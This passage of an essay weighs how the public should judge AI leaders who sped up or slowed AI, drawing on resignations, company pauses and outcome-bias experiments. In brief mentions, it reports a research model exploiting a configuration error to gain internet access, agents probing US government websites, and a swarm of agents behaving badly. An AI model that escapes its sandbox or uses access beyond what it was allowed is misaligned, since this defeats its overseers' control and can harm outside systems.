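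Jacob Coxon resigned much more publicly. He was 27 and had spent three years working on pretraining, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. On 8 September 2026 he announced that he was leaving the industry and wrote that the two companies were "gambling with our lives". Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, points out that Coxon criticised the companies' safety work as inadequate under the pressure of competition, not as fake. He also thought that private companies should not be deciding alone whether to build such powerful systems.

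Coxon's posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). Senator Bernie Sanders agreed with him and said he would soon introduce a bill to pause AI development. Dario Amodei published his call for a slower pace four days after Coxon resigned.

Coxon may have influenced Amodei, but the evidence is weak. The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown* reports that Anthropic had made a similar call in June, and that more than 1,000 employees of AI companies, including Amodei, had signed a petition asking the US government to help pace AI development. Amodei gives two other reasons for changing his mind: AI had begun to speed up its own development, and the Hugging Face incident had shown how badly a swarm of agents could behave.

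Evan Hubinger of Anthropic replied that Coxon was right about the danger, and admitted that the company did not yet have a plan for making superintelligence safe, but he stayed. Coxon's decision to leave and Hubinger's decision to stay could both be right, because they did different jobs. Hubinger works on safety, so his leaving might make AI more dangerous. Coxon worked on making models more capable, so he had less reason to stay.

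A company can come under more pressure when several people resign. Jan Leike, who had helped lead a safety team at OpenAI, left in May 2024 and complained that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI had to reassure the public about safety, according to Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024).

When OpenAI paused some of its work in August 2026, Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety non-profit Fathom, argued that even more researchers would have left without the pause. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports his view and names several people with safety roles who had recently left. If Freedman is right, people who resigned earlier may deserve some credit for the pause, even if nothing seemed to change when they left. But if the most cautious people keep leaving, less cautious people will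 make the decisions.

### Refusing when it makes no difference

Suppose a researcher turns down a job at an AI company, somebody equally good takes it, and nobody hears about her refusal. Her decision changes neither when AI arrives nor how risky it is. Bernard Williams's idea that we are specially responsible for what we do ourselves explains why the refusal could still matter to her, but it is less clear why anyone else should give her credit for it.

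One answer is that a researcher who refused to work on AI has avoided complicity. The philosopher Christopher Kutz discusses the Allied bombing of Dresden in 1945, which involved so many aircraft that no single airman made a noticeable difference to the firestorm. Kutz thinks each airman was still accountable for it, because each knowingly joined a shared effort to destroy the city. Similarly, if building AI is reckless, the researcher would have been accountable for it had she joined.

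That only makes her blameless, though, like everyone else who never worked on AI. She deserves praise if she gave up something important to stay out of it. Coxon had joined Anthropic only that year, and both of his employers were preparing to sell shares to the public, so leaving probably cost him a lot of money.

But a person can care too much about avoiding any part in wrongdoing. If a good nurse leaves a badly run hospital because she wants no connection with its mistakes, and her patients then get worse care, she has put her conscience ahead of their well-being. An AI safety researcher who could make a company's systems safer has a similar reason to stay.

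The researcher may also have been wrong about AI. If speeding it up was a good bet all along, her refusal did not keep her from taking part in anything bad. She could still deserve credit for making a sacrifice to act on a reasonable view of the evidence, but not for being right.

### Slowing one's own company

The head of an AI company can slow AI down directly. Amodei says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or much of its commercial lead. In the best-known example, Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and decided to use it for safety research instead of releasing it to the public. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November and started the rush of investment.

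Suppose Anthropic had launched Claude four months before ChatGPT and started the same rush. Later models would have arrived about two months sooner if the field was moving at half its later speed until ChatGPT's launch, or about three and a half weeks sooner if it was moving at 80% of that speed. On these assumptions, Anthropic gave the world that much more time when it passed up the chance to launch the first popular chatbot. Few people notice this kind of restraint because the rush happened anyway.

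Anthropic had also committed to pause training powerful models if they became too capable for it to control. It withdrew that commitment in February 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). A company deserves less credit for promising restraint if it drops the promise when keeping it might become expensive.

In August 2026, OpenAI paused some work on its models days after Anthropic had said that its own safeguards made a pause unnecessary. Anthropic may have been less cautious, or it may have had better safeguards and less need to pause. The number of times a company has paused is therefore a poor measure of its caution.

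OpenAI stopped training again in September. A research model had exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The company had also just disclosed that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on US government websites. Condon's *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (2026) reports that the company promised to resume only when it was confident that it had more safeguards in place. It had resumed by late October.

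Anthropic has put off pretraining its next model until January, and Amodei says no incident prompted the decision. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him calling a six-week delay "very substantial" when American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic is also moving more than 100 employees to safety work. The transfers may matter more than the delay, because those employees can keep working on safety after pretraining starts.

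If Amodei's account is accurate, Anthropic deserves more credit for its delay than OpenAI does for its September pause. A factory owner does more by stopping the machines to prevent a first accident than by stopping them after one, when anyone would expect it. Still, OpenAI could have carried on, and its leaders say the pause came at "a real competitive cost".

Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, argues that companies should give themselves "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards rather than aim for a fixed delay. By that test, a company would show restraint most clearly if it planned to wait six weeks, found that its safeguards still weren't good enough, and kept waiting.

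### Working for a limit on everyone

The main weakness of slowing down alone is that rivals can catch up. A limit that binds every company avoids this, and each company gives up much less because they all slow down together. So calling for such a limit is weaker evidence that a leader is willing to make sacrifices than pausing alone is, although it could do far more good.

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter that called on all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. Thousands of people signed it, including Elon Musk, who had registered xAI earlier that month, but the laboratories did not pause training.

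Amodei objects that nobody could have used the extra time well. The models of 2023 could not act coherently as agents or deceive people in any significant way. He says that studying them to learn about the dangers of later systems would have been like experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. He thinks today's models, by contrast, can teach researchers a great deal, so an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk.

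This is a good argument about technical research. If a pause in 2023 had only made every later model arrive six months late, researchers would have had no more time with the powerful models of 2026 before even stronger ones replaced them. But the signatories also wanted laboratories and outside experts to use the pause to agree on shared safety rules, with independent experts checking that companies followed them. Amodei's own plan of September 2026 begins with outside evaluators working inside AI companies.

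Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* also compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello to another tree. If governments are that slow, it made sense to start asking them for rules in 2023, before the rules were urgent. The signatories therefore deserve some credit for seeing early that outside checks would be necessary, even if a six-month pause would have taught researchers little.

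By September 2026, calls for restraint had become much more common among AI leaders. After Amodei published his plan, Musk wrote "Dario is right", and Sam Altman agreed that companies needed to pace frontier AI development and said OpenAI would accept similar outside oversight. Demis Hassabis also supported a slower pace. In the plan's later steps, companies in democratic countries would agree on limits, with governments' help where the law makes this difficult, and governments would then seek an agreement with authoritarian countries.

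President Trump opposed slowing AI down. He said that "very negative forces" were raising fears of things that would not happen, and later that the United States would not be "putting on brakes". In November Amodei asked Congress for rules governing all frontier companies. His proposals met with a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic, according to *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026).

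On 30 November, the day Amodei published those proposals, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, suggested that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. The two men wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that gave up humanity's control over its future. But Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies obeyed it, or what would happen to one that didn't. A company can therefore promise to obey such a limit without knowing whether it will ever have to slow down.

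A campaign for a limit can be worth the effort even if it fails. Suppose a campaigner raises the chance of a binding agreement by one percentage point, and the agreement would delay AI by a year and cut the risk of extinction by three percentage points. The campaign saves an expected 2.5 million lives by making extinction less likely and loses at most about 620,000 through delay. There is still a good chance that no agreement follows and the campaigner seems to have achieved nothing.

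### Speeding AI up first and slowing it down later

Many of the people now asking for restraint helped create the need for it. Landymore mocked Altman for worrying that AI was moving too fast, writing, "If only there was someone who could do something about it." Altman can slow his own company without waiting for an agreement, and he did so in September. But in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, he and Brockman say that it is imperative to keep building smarter AI and that limits on superintelligence are compatible with doing so.

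A camper who carelessly starts a forest fire, then calls the fire brigade and stays to help put it out, deserves some credit for staying, especially if he puts himself in danger. But he deserves less credit than a passing hiker who does the same work, because starting the fire gave him a stronger duty to help. His help also doesn't make starting the fire any less careless.

If an AI leader was reckless in 2020, calling for restraint in 2026 doesn't change that. But slowing down later can reduce the danger and so leave the leader with less harm to answer for. How much it reduces the danger depends on when safety research does the most good.

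Suppose a leader once brought advanced AI forward by 13 months and later delays the whole field by six weeks. If research always cuts the risk by 10% a year, the lost 13 months would have removed about 11% of the risk, while the extra six weeks remove only about 1%. But in one of Nick Bostrom's scenarios, research cuts the risk by 5% a year before AGI exists and at a rate of 70% a year just after. Then the 13 months would have removed about 5% of the risk, and six weeks just after AGI would remove about 13%. A short delay at the right time could therefore more than make up for a much larger speed-up earlier, provided that the whole field slows down and uses the time well.

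A leader might go further and claim to have nothing to make up for, because hurrying early and slowing down near the end was the best plan. This defence is stronger if the leader really had such a plan. In January 2026 Amodei wrote that the idea of stopping AI, or even slowing it substantially, was fundamentally untenable, partly because authoritarian countries would carry on. By September he was calling for AI companies to slow down. He deserves credit for changing his mind publicly when the evidence changed, but he can hardly have spent the earlier years counting on a slowdown he thought was impossible.

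## How far do people judge a gamble by its result?

Results usually change how people judge a risky choice, whether or not they should. Psychologists call this outcome bias when the result gives no relevant information about the quality of the decision. If people judge AI leaders this way, they will think a reckless leader was wise if AI goes well, and that a careful one was reckless if it goes badly.

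### Surgery that succeeds and surgery that kills

In *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) gave 20 students at the University of Pennsylvania a list of medical decisions to rate. One concerned a 55-year-old man who had stopped working because of chest pain. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from the operation. His doctor decides to operate. In one version the operation succeeds, and in the other the man dies.

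The students rated the thinking behind each decision from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). On average they gave the doctor 0.85 when the patient lived and −0.05 when he died. When the patient made the decision himself, the ratings were 1.00 and 0.75. Every student rated both versions, and many repeated their first answer from memory, so the outcome probably affects judgments more than these ratings show.

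Baron and Hershey asked the last eight students whether they should have taken the outcome into account. Seven said no, but their ratings showed the bias too.

Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the heart surgery case with 692 people online, each of whom read only one version. The doctor scored 1.81 if the patient lived and 0.45 if he died. Cohen's *d*, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the answers, was 1.10 when the doctor decided and 0.77 when the patient did. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

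Unlike the Pennsylvania students, most of these people said that the outcome *should* count. Only 44 said it should not, and even they rated the successful decision higher. Many people may therefore judge decisions by their results on principle rather than by mistake. But they said whether the outcome should count after rating the decision, so some may have been defending their ratings.

Participants also held the decision-maker slightly more responsible for a success than for a death (6.0 versus 5.5 on a seven-point scale). Similarly, a lucky AI leader could get credit for a good result as well as a better rating for the decision.

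Expertise does not remove the effect. AHRQ PSNet's *Effect of outcome on physician judgments of appropriateness of care* (2011) summarises a 1991 trial in which experienced anaesthetists reviewed 21 cases where something had gone wrong. Each case had two versions, identical except for how badly the patient was hurt. The anaesthetists were about 30 percentage points less likely to call the care appropriate when the injury was permanent.

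### Gamblers and people who refuse to gamble

Someone reading about a doctor might suspect that the doctor knew more than the story says. Baron and Hershey ruled this out with gambles decided by a fair roulette wheel. In one, a man chooses between a certain $200 and an 80% chance of $300. Forty students rated his decision from −30 to 30:

| What he chose | How the gamble turned out, or would have | Average rating |
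|---|---|---|
| The gamble | Won | 7.5 |
| The gamble | Lost | −6.5 |
| The certain $200 | Would have lost | 15.1 |
| The certain $200 | Would have won | 9.3 |

The man who plays safe loses some approval when the gamble would have paid off. People who tried to slow AI down will be in his position if AI goes well. But across all the gambles in the experiment, missing a win lowered approval of the cautious person only about half as much as losing lowered approval of the gambler. In the $200 case, the cautious man who missed a win still got slightly more approval than the gambler who won.

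In another experiment, 111 students in a university class imagined that a classmate was drawing cards for both of them, and that each would get $20 for a red card. One deck was half red, and the other had an unknown mix. In some versions, the classmate drew from the unknown deck first and then switched to the half-red one. Switching makes sense after a black card, which suggests that less than half of the unknown deck is red, but not after a red card.

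When the student had won both draws, 13 people became more willing to let the student choose for them again and one became less willing. When the student had lost both, three became more willing and 12 became less willing, even though the losing student had decided better. The money was imaginary, but the result is worrying for AI because a leader whose first gamble succeeds may find it easier to get permission for the next one.

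### Wrongness, blame and punishment

People can think that a choice was wrong without thinking that anyone deserves punishment for it, and results affect these judgements differently. Cushman (2008), in *Crime and punishment*, used stories such as one about Jenny, who is welding metal with a partner in a sculpture class. The stories varied whether Jenny wanted to burn her partner's hand, whether she believed that she would, and whether she did. A separate group of 160 people answered each question. This is how much of the variation in their answers each factor explained:

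| Question | What Jenny believed | What she wanted | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| How wrong was it? | 62% | 21% | 3% |
| Was it permissible? | 63% | 21% | 3% |
| How much blame does she deserve? | 50% | 13% | 22% |
| How much punishment? | 38% | 30% | 20% |

Marta and Helen, the two imaginary leaders, took the same 10% risk of catastrophe with opposite results. If people judged them as they judged Jenny, they would call the two choices about equally wrong but blame Helen more and want her punished more harshly. However, in the stories about Jenny, she either expects harm or doesn't, rather than knowing the chance of it, so the percentages may not apply to Marta and Helen.

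In some of Cushman's stories, the partner lets go in time but then picks up a different piece of hot metal and gets burned. People blamed Jenny *less* for trying to burn her partner in these stories than when nobody got burned. They seem to have looked for the cause of the injury, found that it wasn't Jenny, and partly excused her. In the same way, a reckless AI company might escape some blame if a rival caused a disaster first.

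### Seeing both results side by side

In *No luck for moral luck*, Kneer and Machery suspected that results affect people's judgments much less when they can compare the lucky person with the unlucky one. They wrote two stories in which a mother leaves her two-year-old son beside a full bath for five minutes while she answers the phone. Anna comes back to find her son drowned, while Beth finds hers standing where she left him.

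In the first study, 196 people each read about one mother. In the second, 95 people read about both. The middle columns give the effect of the result as Cohen's *d*:

| Judgement | People who read one story | People who read both | Share of those reading both who judged the mothers the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongness | 0.44 | 0.16 | 89% |
| Blame | 0.39 | 0.24 | 87% |
| Permissibility | 0.26 | 0.06 | 96% |
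| Punishment | 0.79 | 0.47 | 64% |

So most people, when they think about it, agree with the philosophers who say that luck should not affect blame. Punishment is different, since about a third still wanted the two mothers punished differently. Kneer and Machery also found that judgments of blame followed the same pattern as judgments of wrongness, whereas Cushman had found that they followed the same pattern as judgments of punishment. The wording may explain some of this, because Cushman asked how much "blame" people deserved and Kneer and Machery asked how "blameworthy" they were.

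Kneer and Machery point out that everyday life is like the first study, because people see what happened and rarely compare it with what might have happened. Only one of the two worlds, Marta's or Helen's, will come about, and the people judging will have to imagine the other.

### How hindsight changes the risk people see

Anna's bad luck also made her choice look more dangerous. In a further study with 566 people, those who read that the boy drowned put the probability of an accident at 59% on average, against 47% for those who read that he was fine. The first group thought that Anna should have seen this greater danger, but not that she had known more than Beth.

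Kneer and Skoczeń, in *Outcome effects, moral luck and the hindsight bias*, looked for ways to prevent this in ten experiments with 2,043 people. Their main story is about Ms Russel, a strawberry farmer whose workers live near a river that flooded two years ago. She spends the flood-protection money on refurbishing the workers' kitchens. In one ending the river stays low, and in the other a sudden downpour floods the houses, killing a worker and his two children.

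The flood made people think that the risk had been higher, that Ms Russel had been more negligent and that she deserved more blame. This table shows how strongly the ending affected their verdicts, again as Cohen's *d*:

| What participants did or learned | Effect on blame | Effect on punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Read one ending | 0.70 | 1.18 |
| Estimated the risk before reading the ending | 0.56 | 0.83 |
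| Read both endings, then learned which was real | 0.48 | 0.44 |
| Heard from an expert witness that the risk had been 5% | 0.38 | 0.63 |

Estimating the risk beforehand made no statistically reliable difference. Thinking about both endings made the effect on blame roughly half as large as it was for people in the same experiment who read only one. The expert made people's risk estimates about the same whichever ending they had read, although more than half still put the risk above 5%. A second story, about a speeding driver, gave broadly similar results, except that the expert reduced the effect on punishment less.

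An expert witness would be hard to find for AI, because experts disagree widely about the risk. Without an agreed figure, hindsight can more easily influence how people judge that risk. If AI goes well, many people will probably decide that the danger was never very great. A good result would only partly justify that conclusion, since it is weak evidence that the risk was low.

The flood experiments compare a disaster with an uneventful season, so the difference could arise because the disaster raises people's estimates of the risk or because the quiet season lowers them. The heart surgery studies have the same limitation, as Aiyer and colleagues acknowledge, because nobody rated the decision without knowing how it ended. So it is uncertain how much of the effect would help a lucky leader.

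### Managers saved by luck

A near miss ought to make people more worried, but Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How near-misses influence decision making under risk*, proposed that managers count near misses as successes and feel safer afterwards.

In one study, people evaluated the manager of an unmanned space mission who had neglected a possible design problem. Some read that the mission went smoothly, some that the problem occurred and only luck saved the spacecraft, and some that the mission failed. People rated the manager saved by luck about the same as the one whose mission had no trouble, and were harsh only when the mission failed.

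Near misses also change what people do next. In another experiment, participants steered a simulated Mars rover and decided whether to drive on when a severe storm was forecast. Everyone saw the same data on failures, but Dillon and Tinsley told only one group that the rover had come through earlier storms. According to *How to Avoid Catastrophe*, a 2011 article by Tinsley, Dillon and Peter Madsen, the storm had a 40% chance of wrecking the wheels. About three-quarters of those told about the earlier storms drove on, compared with 13% of the others.

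Tinsley, Dillon and Matthew Cronin found in 2012 that people who thought of a near miss as a disaster that *did not* happen took more risks, while those who thought of it as a disaster that *almost* happened took more care. People could truthfully describe the Hugging Face incident either as an attack that hurt nobody or as a warning of something much worse. If these experiments are a guide, the public's view of the leaders involved will depend heavily on which description people hear.

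### The chairman who only wanted profit

In 2003 the philosopher Joshua Knobe asked 78 people in a Manhattan park about a story in which a vice-president tells the chairman of a company that a new programme will increase profits and also harm the environment. The chairman answers that he doesn't care at all about the environment and just wants to make as much profit as he can. The programme goes ahead and harms the environment. Others read the same story with "help" in place of "harm".

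Of those who read about the harm, 82% said the chairman had harmed the environment intentionally, while only 23% of the other group said he had helped it intentionally. In this and a similar experiment about soldiers, people rated blame at an average of 4.8 out of 6 when the side effect was harmful, but praise at only 1.4 when it was helpful.

If this pattern holds, an AI leader who said he cared only about profit would get heavy blame for a catastrophe he had been warned about and little praise for cures he had been told to expect. But the chairman's good deed was modest, so we can't tell from Knobe's experiment whether people would be as grudging towards someone whose greed had led to a cure for their own illness.

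Later studies suggest that the chairman got so little praise because of his motive, not simply because the benefit was a side effect. Kupfer, Fessler and colleagues (2026), in *Mental states*, review this research and conclude that praise usually depends less than blame on what a person intended. For example, people blame a man less for smashing a window if uncontrollable anger drove him to do it, but they don't praise him less for giving away his coat if uncontrollable sympathy drove him to do it. But people do give more praise to someone who wants to help than to someone who helps for selfish reasons. Kupfer and colleagues suggest that people are less strict about praise because it does little harm, whereas blame hurts its target and can provoke retaliation.

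A leader who sincerely wanted to cure diseases and succeeded mostly by luck might therefore get nearly as much praise as one who succeeded by skill.

Mixed motives may be the most damaging. In experiments published in 2014, George Newman and Daylian Cain described a man who wants to win a woman's affection and so volunteers at the homeless shelter where she works. People thought worse of him than of a man who, for the same reason, took a job at the coffee shop where the woman worked, although only the volunteer did any good. Newman and Cain argue that the volunteer makes people think of how he would have behaved if he had been unselfish, and he compares badly with that.

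This could hurt the leaders who talk most about benefiting humanity. If people believe that the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic mainly wanted money or power, they may judge them more harshly than the head of a chip company that never claimed any aim but business. If people believe that these leaders really were concerned about humanity, they should give them more praise than the head of the chip company.

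### "If I don't do it, someone else will"

In *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes* (2020), the economists Armin Falk, Thomas Neuber and Nora Szech tested whether people behave worse when their own choice is unlikely to matter. Participants could take money and have a mouse killed, or refuse the money and save the mouse. Some decided alone about one mouse. Others decided in groups of eight about eight mice, and all eight mice were killed if anyone in the group took the money.

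A person in a group can save the mice only if the other seven all refuse. If each is equally likely to refuse or accept, the chance that all seven refuse is 1 in 128. Significantly more people agreed to the killing in groups than alone, and their beliefs about whether their choice would matter explained much of the difference. Falk, Neuber and Szech found the same pattern when the choice concerned a charity instead of mice.

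An AI founder who expects rivals to go ahead anyway is in a similar position. Such beliefs can also do damage. If all eight people in the experiment would have refused alone, but each takes the money because he expects somebody else to, the mice die only because everyone thought they would die anyway.

In *The Limits to Moral Erosion in Markets* (2023), Björn Bartling and Yagiz Özdemir tested when people act on the excuse that somebody else would do it anyway. They gave people the chance to take a selfish action that somebody else could take if they declined. Being replaceable made people more likely to take it only when they had no shared social norm that the action was immoral. In 2015 there was hardly any shared view about whether it was wrong to start a company to build human-level AI, so founders were in the situation where the excuse is most tempting.

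A 2015 study by Bartling, Urs Fischbacher and Simeon Schudy bears on whether other people accept the excuse. People voted one after another on how to divide money between themselves and recipients who had no vote. The recipients could then punish individual voters, and they punished the person who cast the deciding vote for an unpopular division significantly more than the other voters.

So people seem to go easier on someone whose choice made no difference. But everyone could count the votes and see that those voters were replaceable. An AI leader who says that a rival would have done the same is asking the public to accept a claim about something that never happened, and the study does not show that people would be as lenient in that case.

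### From strangers in a story to famous people

None of these experiments were about AI developers. In most of them, students or paid online participants, many of them American, spent a few minutes judging a stranger who makes one decision with a clear result. Amodei, Altman and Hassabis have each made hundreds of decisions over more than a decade, and the public already has opinions about all three.

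Those opinions will affect how people read the evidence. Kupfer and colleagues describe an experiment by the psychologist Mark Alicke about a driver who causes an accident while speeding home. People judged him more reckless when he was hurrying to hide cocaine than when he was hurrying to hide an anniversary present, although he drove the same way. Someone who already thinks an AI leader is greedy may likewise see carelessness in a safety decision that another person would find reasonable.

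Political loyalty can have the same effect. In one American study in the review, people blamed a wrongdoer less after learning that the wrong was accidental or that the person had a good reason for it, but the reduction was smaller when the wrongdoer belonged to the other party. If AI becomes a party issue, Americans could disagree for decades about how to judge a leader, even if they read the same emails.

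The experiments also provide little evidence about how verdicts change over time. Decades of books, trials and released documents could teach people how risky the choices were and so weaken the effect of the result. Or people could forget the details and remember only the outcome. Kupfer and colleagues expect intentions to matter even less outside the laboratory, because real intentions are harder to discern than those in a short story, which tells the reader what the character wanted.

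Scale is another problem, because the flood killed only three people. Nobody can work out from the participants' answers how survivors would judge someone who had helped to cause billions of deaths, or how grateful people would be to someone who had helped to cure most diseases. The participants also had nothing at stake. A woman whose father lived because a cure came a year early will not judge the people who hurried AI as calmly as a participant judges Ms Russel.

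## How have the public and the press judged the builders of dangerous technology?

AI leaders often compare themselves to the people who built the atomic bomb. In 2023 Sam Altman pointed out to The New York Times that he shares a birthday with J. Robert Oppenheimer, who ran the laboratory that designed the bomb. Dario Amodei used to give every new Anthropic employee a copy of Richard Rhodes's history *The Making of the Atomic Bomb*, according to VandeHei. People have judged the bomb's builders for more than eighty years, and their verdicts have changed several times.

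### Szilard and Oppenheimer

The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. After scientists in Berlin split the uranium atom in 1938, he urged other physicists to keep related results secret, but a team in Paris published anyway. In 1939 he drafted the letter in which Albert Einstein warned President Roosevelt that Germany might build an atomic bomb.

It is unclear how much this letter sped up the bomb. Roosevelt set up a committee, which at first gave researchers only $6,000 for materials. The American effort became urgent in 1941, after British scientists concluded that a bomb was feasible.

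In the summer of 1945, after Germany had surrendered, Szilard and 69 colleagues signed a petition asking President Truman not to drop the bomb on Japan unless Japan had seen detailed surrender terms and refused them. Truman probably didn't read the petition before the bombing of Hiroshima.

Oppenheimer, by contrast, joined three other scientists that June in advising the government that they saw no acceptable alternative to using the bomb in war. Edward Teller, a physicist who worked under him, later said Oppenheimer had talked him out of circulating Szilard's petition in the laboratory.

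Japan surrendered within days of the bombings, and Oppenheimer became a national hero. He soon became known for his remorse too. He told Truman that he had blood on his hands, and said in a 1947 lecture that physicists had "known sin". In 1954 the Atomic Energy Commission revoked his security clearance, a day before it was due to expire. The commission cited his character and his past associations with Communists, but he had also made powerful enemies by opposing a rushed programme to build the hydrogen bomb.

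His reputation then slowly recovered. President Johnson gave him the commission's highest award in 1963, and in 2022 the US energy secretary annulled the 1954 decision because the process had been unfair. A year later Christopher Nolan's film about him was a worldwide success.

The result of Oppenheimer's work explains why he became a hero in 1945, but not why his reputation fell in 1954 and had recovered by 2023, since what happened at Hiroshima had not changed. Politics explains the fall much better. It also explains part of the recovery, because people who came to see the 1954 hearing as unjust had a reason to sympathise with him.

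Meanwhile, American support for the bombing itself fell. In August 1945, 85% of Americans told Gallup that they approved of it, but in 2015, 56% told the Pew Research Center that it had been justified. Oppenheimer's remorse may explain why his reputation rose even so, because people who disliked the bombing could still like a man who seemed troubled by it. Yet he said in Tokyo in 1960 that he did not regret his part in the bomb's technical success.

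Szilard tried to stop the bombing with a petition, but far fewer people have heard of him than of Oppenheimer. The petition failed with little notice, while Oppenheimer's rise and fall suit a film. Visible remorse and a dramatic life seem to have helped Oppenheimer's reputation more than trying to stop the bombing helped Szilard's.

Teller's case shows that a reputation can depend heavily on personal conduct. He promoted the hydrogen bomb harder than almost anyone, but many physicists shunned him mainly because he had testified against Oppenheimer in 1954. Hans Bethe, who also worked on the hydrogen bomb, kept his colleagues' respect. AI leaders' colleagues may likewise remember personal betrayals better than the risks those leaders took.

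### Where Amodei's comparison fails

VandeHei, summarizing Kevin Roose's account, writes that Szilard is Amodei's hero and that Amodei has compared himself to Szilard. By this account, Szilard decided that once people knew how to make a nuclear weapon, America had to build or control it, or else lose to Nazi Germany.

Szilard and Amodei each feared a technology, helped to build it because someone worse might get it first, and later asked for restraint. But Szilard had no say over the bomb once the army took charge, and could do little more than petition. Amodei runs his company and can delay a model himself, so in this respect he is closer to General Leslie Groves, who directed the Manhattan Project.

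Their rivals also differ. Szilard feared Hitler's government, which was about to start a world war and whose scientists had just split the atom. VandeHei finds it unclear whether the reckless rival Amodei has in mind is China or Altman, whom Amodei deeply distrusts. Distrust of a former colleague is a much weaker reason to endanger everyone than fear of Hitler, unless there is good evidence that the colleague would be far more careless.

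Szilard also tried secrecy before racing to build the atomic bomb. By contrast, in January 2020 Amodei and his colleagues at OpenAI published their research on scaling laws, which their rivals could then use.

Even if Amodei's case closely matched Szilard's, that would not prove Amodei right. Szilard's fear was reasonable in 1939, but Germany never came close to building a bomb, as Joseph Rotblat learned before he resigned from the Manhattan Project. The weapon Szilard had wanted as protection against Germany destroyed two Japanese cities.

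VandeHei calls Amodei "the survivalist", Altman "the seller" and Demis Hassabis "the scientist". Former colleagues complain that Altman tells different people different things, and VandeHei considers Altman's purpose a mystery. He describes Hassabis as probably the most tormented of the three, a purist who had to join a race he never wanted. These portraits are one journalist's summary of another's interpretation. They deal almost entirely with motives, and a motive such as Hassabis's reluctance does not show how much he sped up AI.

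### Honours and opinion polls

In 2024, Geoffrey Hinton shared the Nobel Prize in physics with John Hopfield for work on neural networks. Hassabis and John Jumper shared half of that year's chemistry prize for AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins. Both prizes were for scientific discoveries, so neither was a judgment on whether anyone should have hurried to build superintelligence. Hinton used the attention to warn about AI, and said he was proud that "one of my students fired Sam Altman", referring to Ilya Sutskever, who had voted to dismiss Altman in 2023.

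Time magazine made "the architects of AI" its Person of the Year for 2025. One of its covers showed eight people, including Altman, Amodei, Hassabis, Elon Musk and Jensen Huang. The title goes to whoever most influenced the year's events, for good or ill, and Hitler and Stalin have both held it, so it does not necessarily imply approval.

Ordinary Americans seem less impressed, when they know who these people are. Tech Oversight (2026), which campaigns against the power of large technology companies, published a poll in January. The polling company Verasight asked 2,000 adults a similar question in April and reported the answers in *Many Americans don't know who Sam Altman is* (2026) and *Half of Americans don't know who Dario Amodei is* (2026).

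| Leader and date | Favourable | Unfavourable | Neutral, no opinion or unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mark Zuckerberg, January | 33% | 49% | 18% |
| Sam Altman, January | 26% | 30% | 44% |
| Sam Altman, April | 18% | 28% | 55% |
| Dario Amodei, April | 12% | 13% | 74% |

The pollsters gave respondents different answer choices, so we can't tell from the figures whether Altman became less popular between January and April. But the April figures for Altman and Amodei are comparable. About three-fifths of people with an opinion of Altman disliked him, while those with an opinion of Amodei were split almost evenly.

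In August CNBC and Generation Lab asked about 1,000 Americans aged 18 to 34 which of nine executives they trusted to act responsibly on AI. Wilkins (2026), in *Young People Hate AI CEOs So Passionately*, reports that 81% did not trust Alex Karp, who runs the software company Palantir, and 69% did not trust Altman. Satya Nadella of Microsoft was the most trusted, at 35%. According to TechSpot's *These are the tech CEOs young people trust most and least* (2026), 31% trusted Altman and 24% trusted Amodei.

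These figures are not good evidence that young Americans think Amodei less responsible than Altman. Altman's two figures add up to 100%, so respondents apparently couldn't answer "don't know". Half of all adults had been unfamiliar with Amodei in April, and many young people who had never heard of him probably said they didn't trust him.

A company can also have a good reputation even if few people know who runs it. Anthropic ranked 15th for reputation among the 100 most visible brands in a poll that Axios (2026) published in May. Opinions of OpenAI increasingly differ by party. Republicans rated it one point higher than Democrats did in 2024, and 12 points higher in 2026.

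The public has little confidence in the industry. Gallup (2026) found that 27% of Americans trusted businesses to use AI responsibly, down from 31% in 2025. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026) reports that the share who felt angry about AI rose from 19% in late 2024 to 30% in August 2026.

All these polls came before several AI leaders endorsed a slower pace in September, so they can't show whether the endorsements improved anyone's reputation. The endorsements don't seem to have turned people against AI itself. In early October, 46% of Americans viewed AI favourably and 45% unfavourably, compared with 42% and 51% a month earlier, according to Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump’s Handling* (2026). Changes this small could partly be chance.

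### The attack on Altman's home

At about 4 a.m. on 10 April 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's house in San Francisco. It set fire to an outside gate but hurt nobody. Police arrested a 20-year-old man from Texas. The authorities allege that he had travelled there to kill Altman and had written about AI's danger to humanity, according to OPB's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home charged* (2026).

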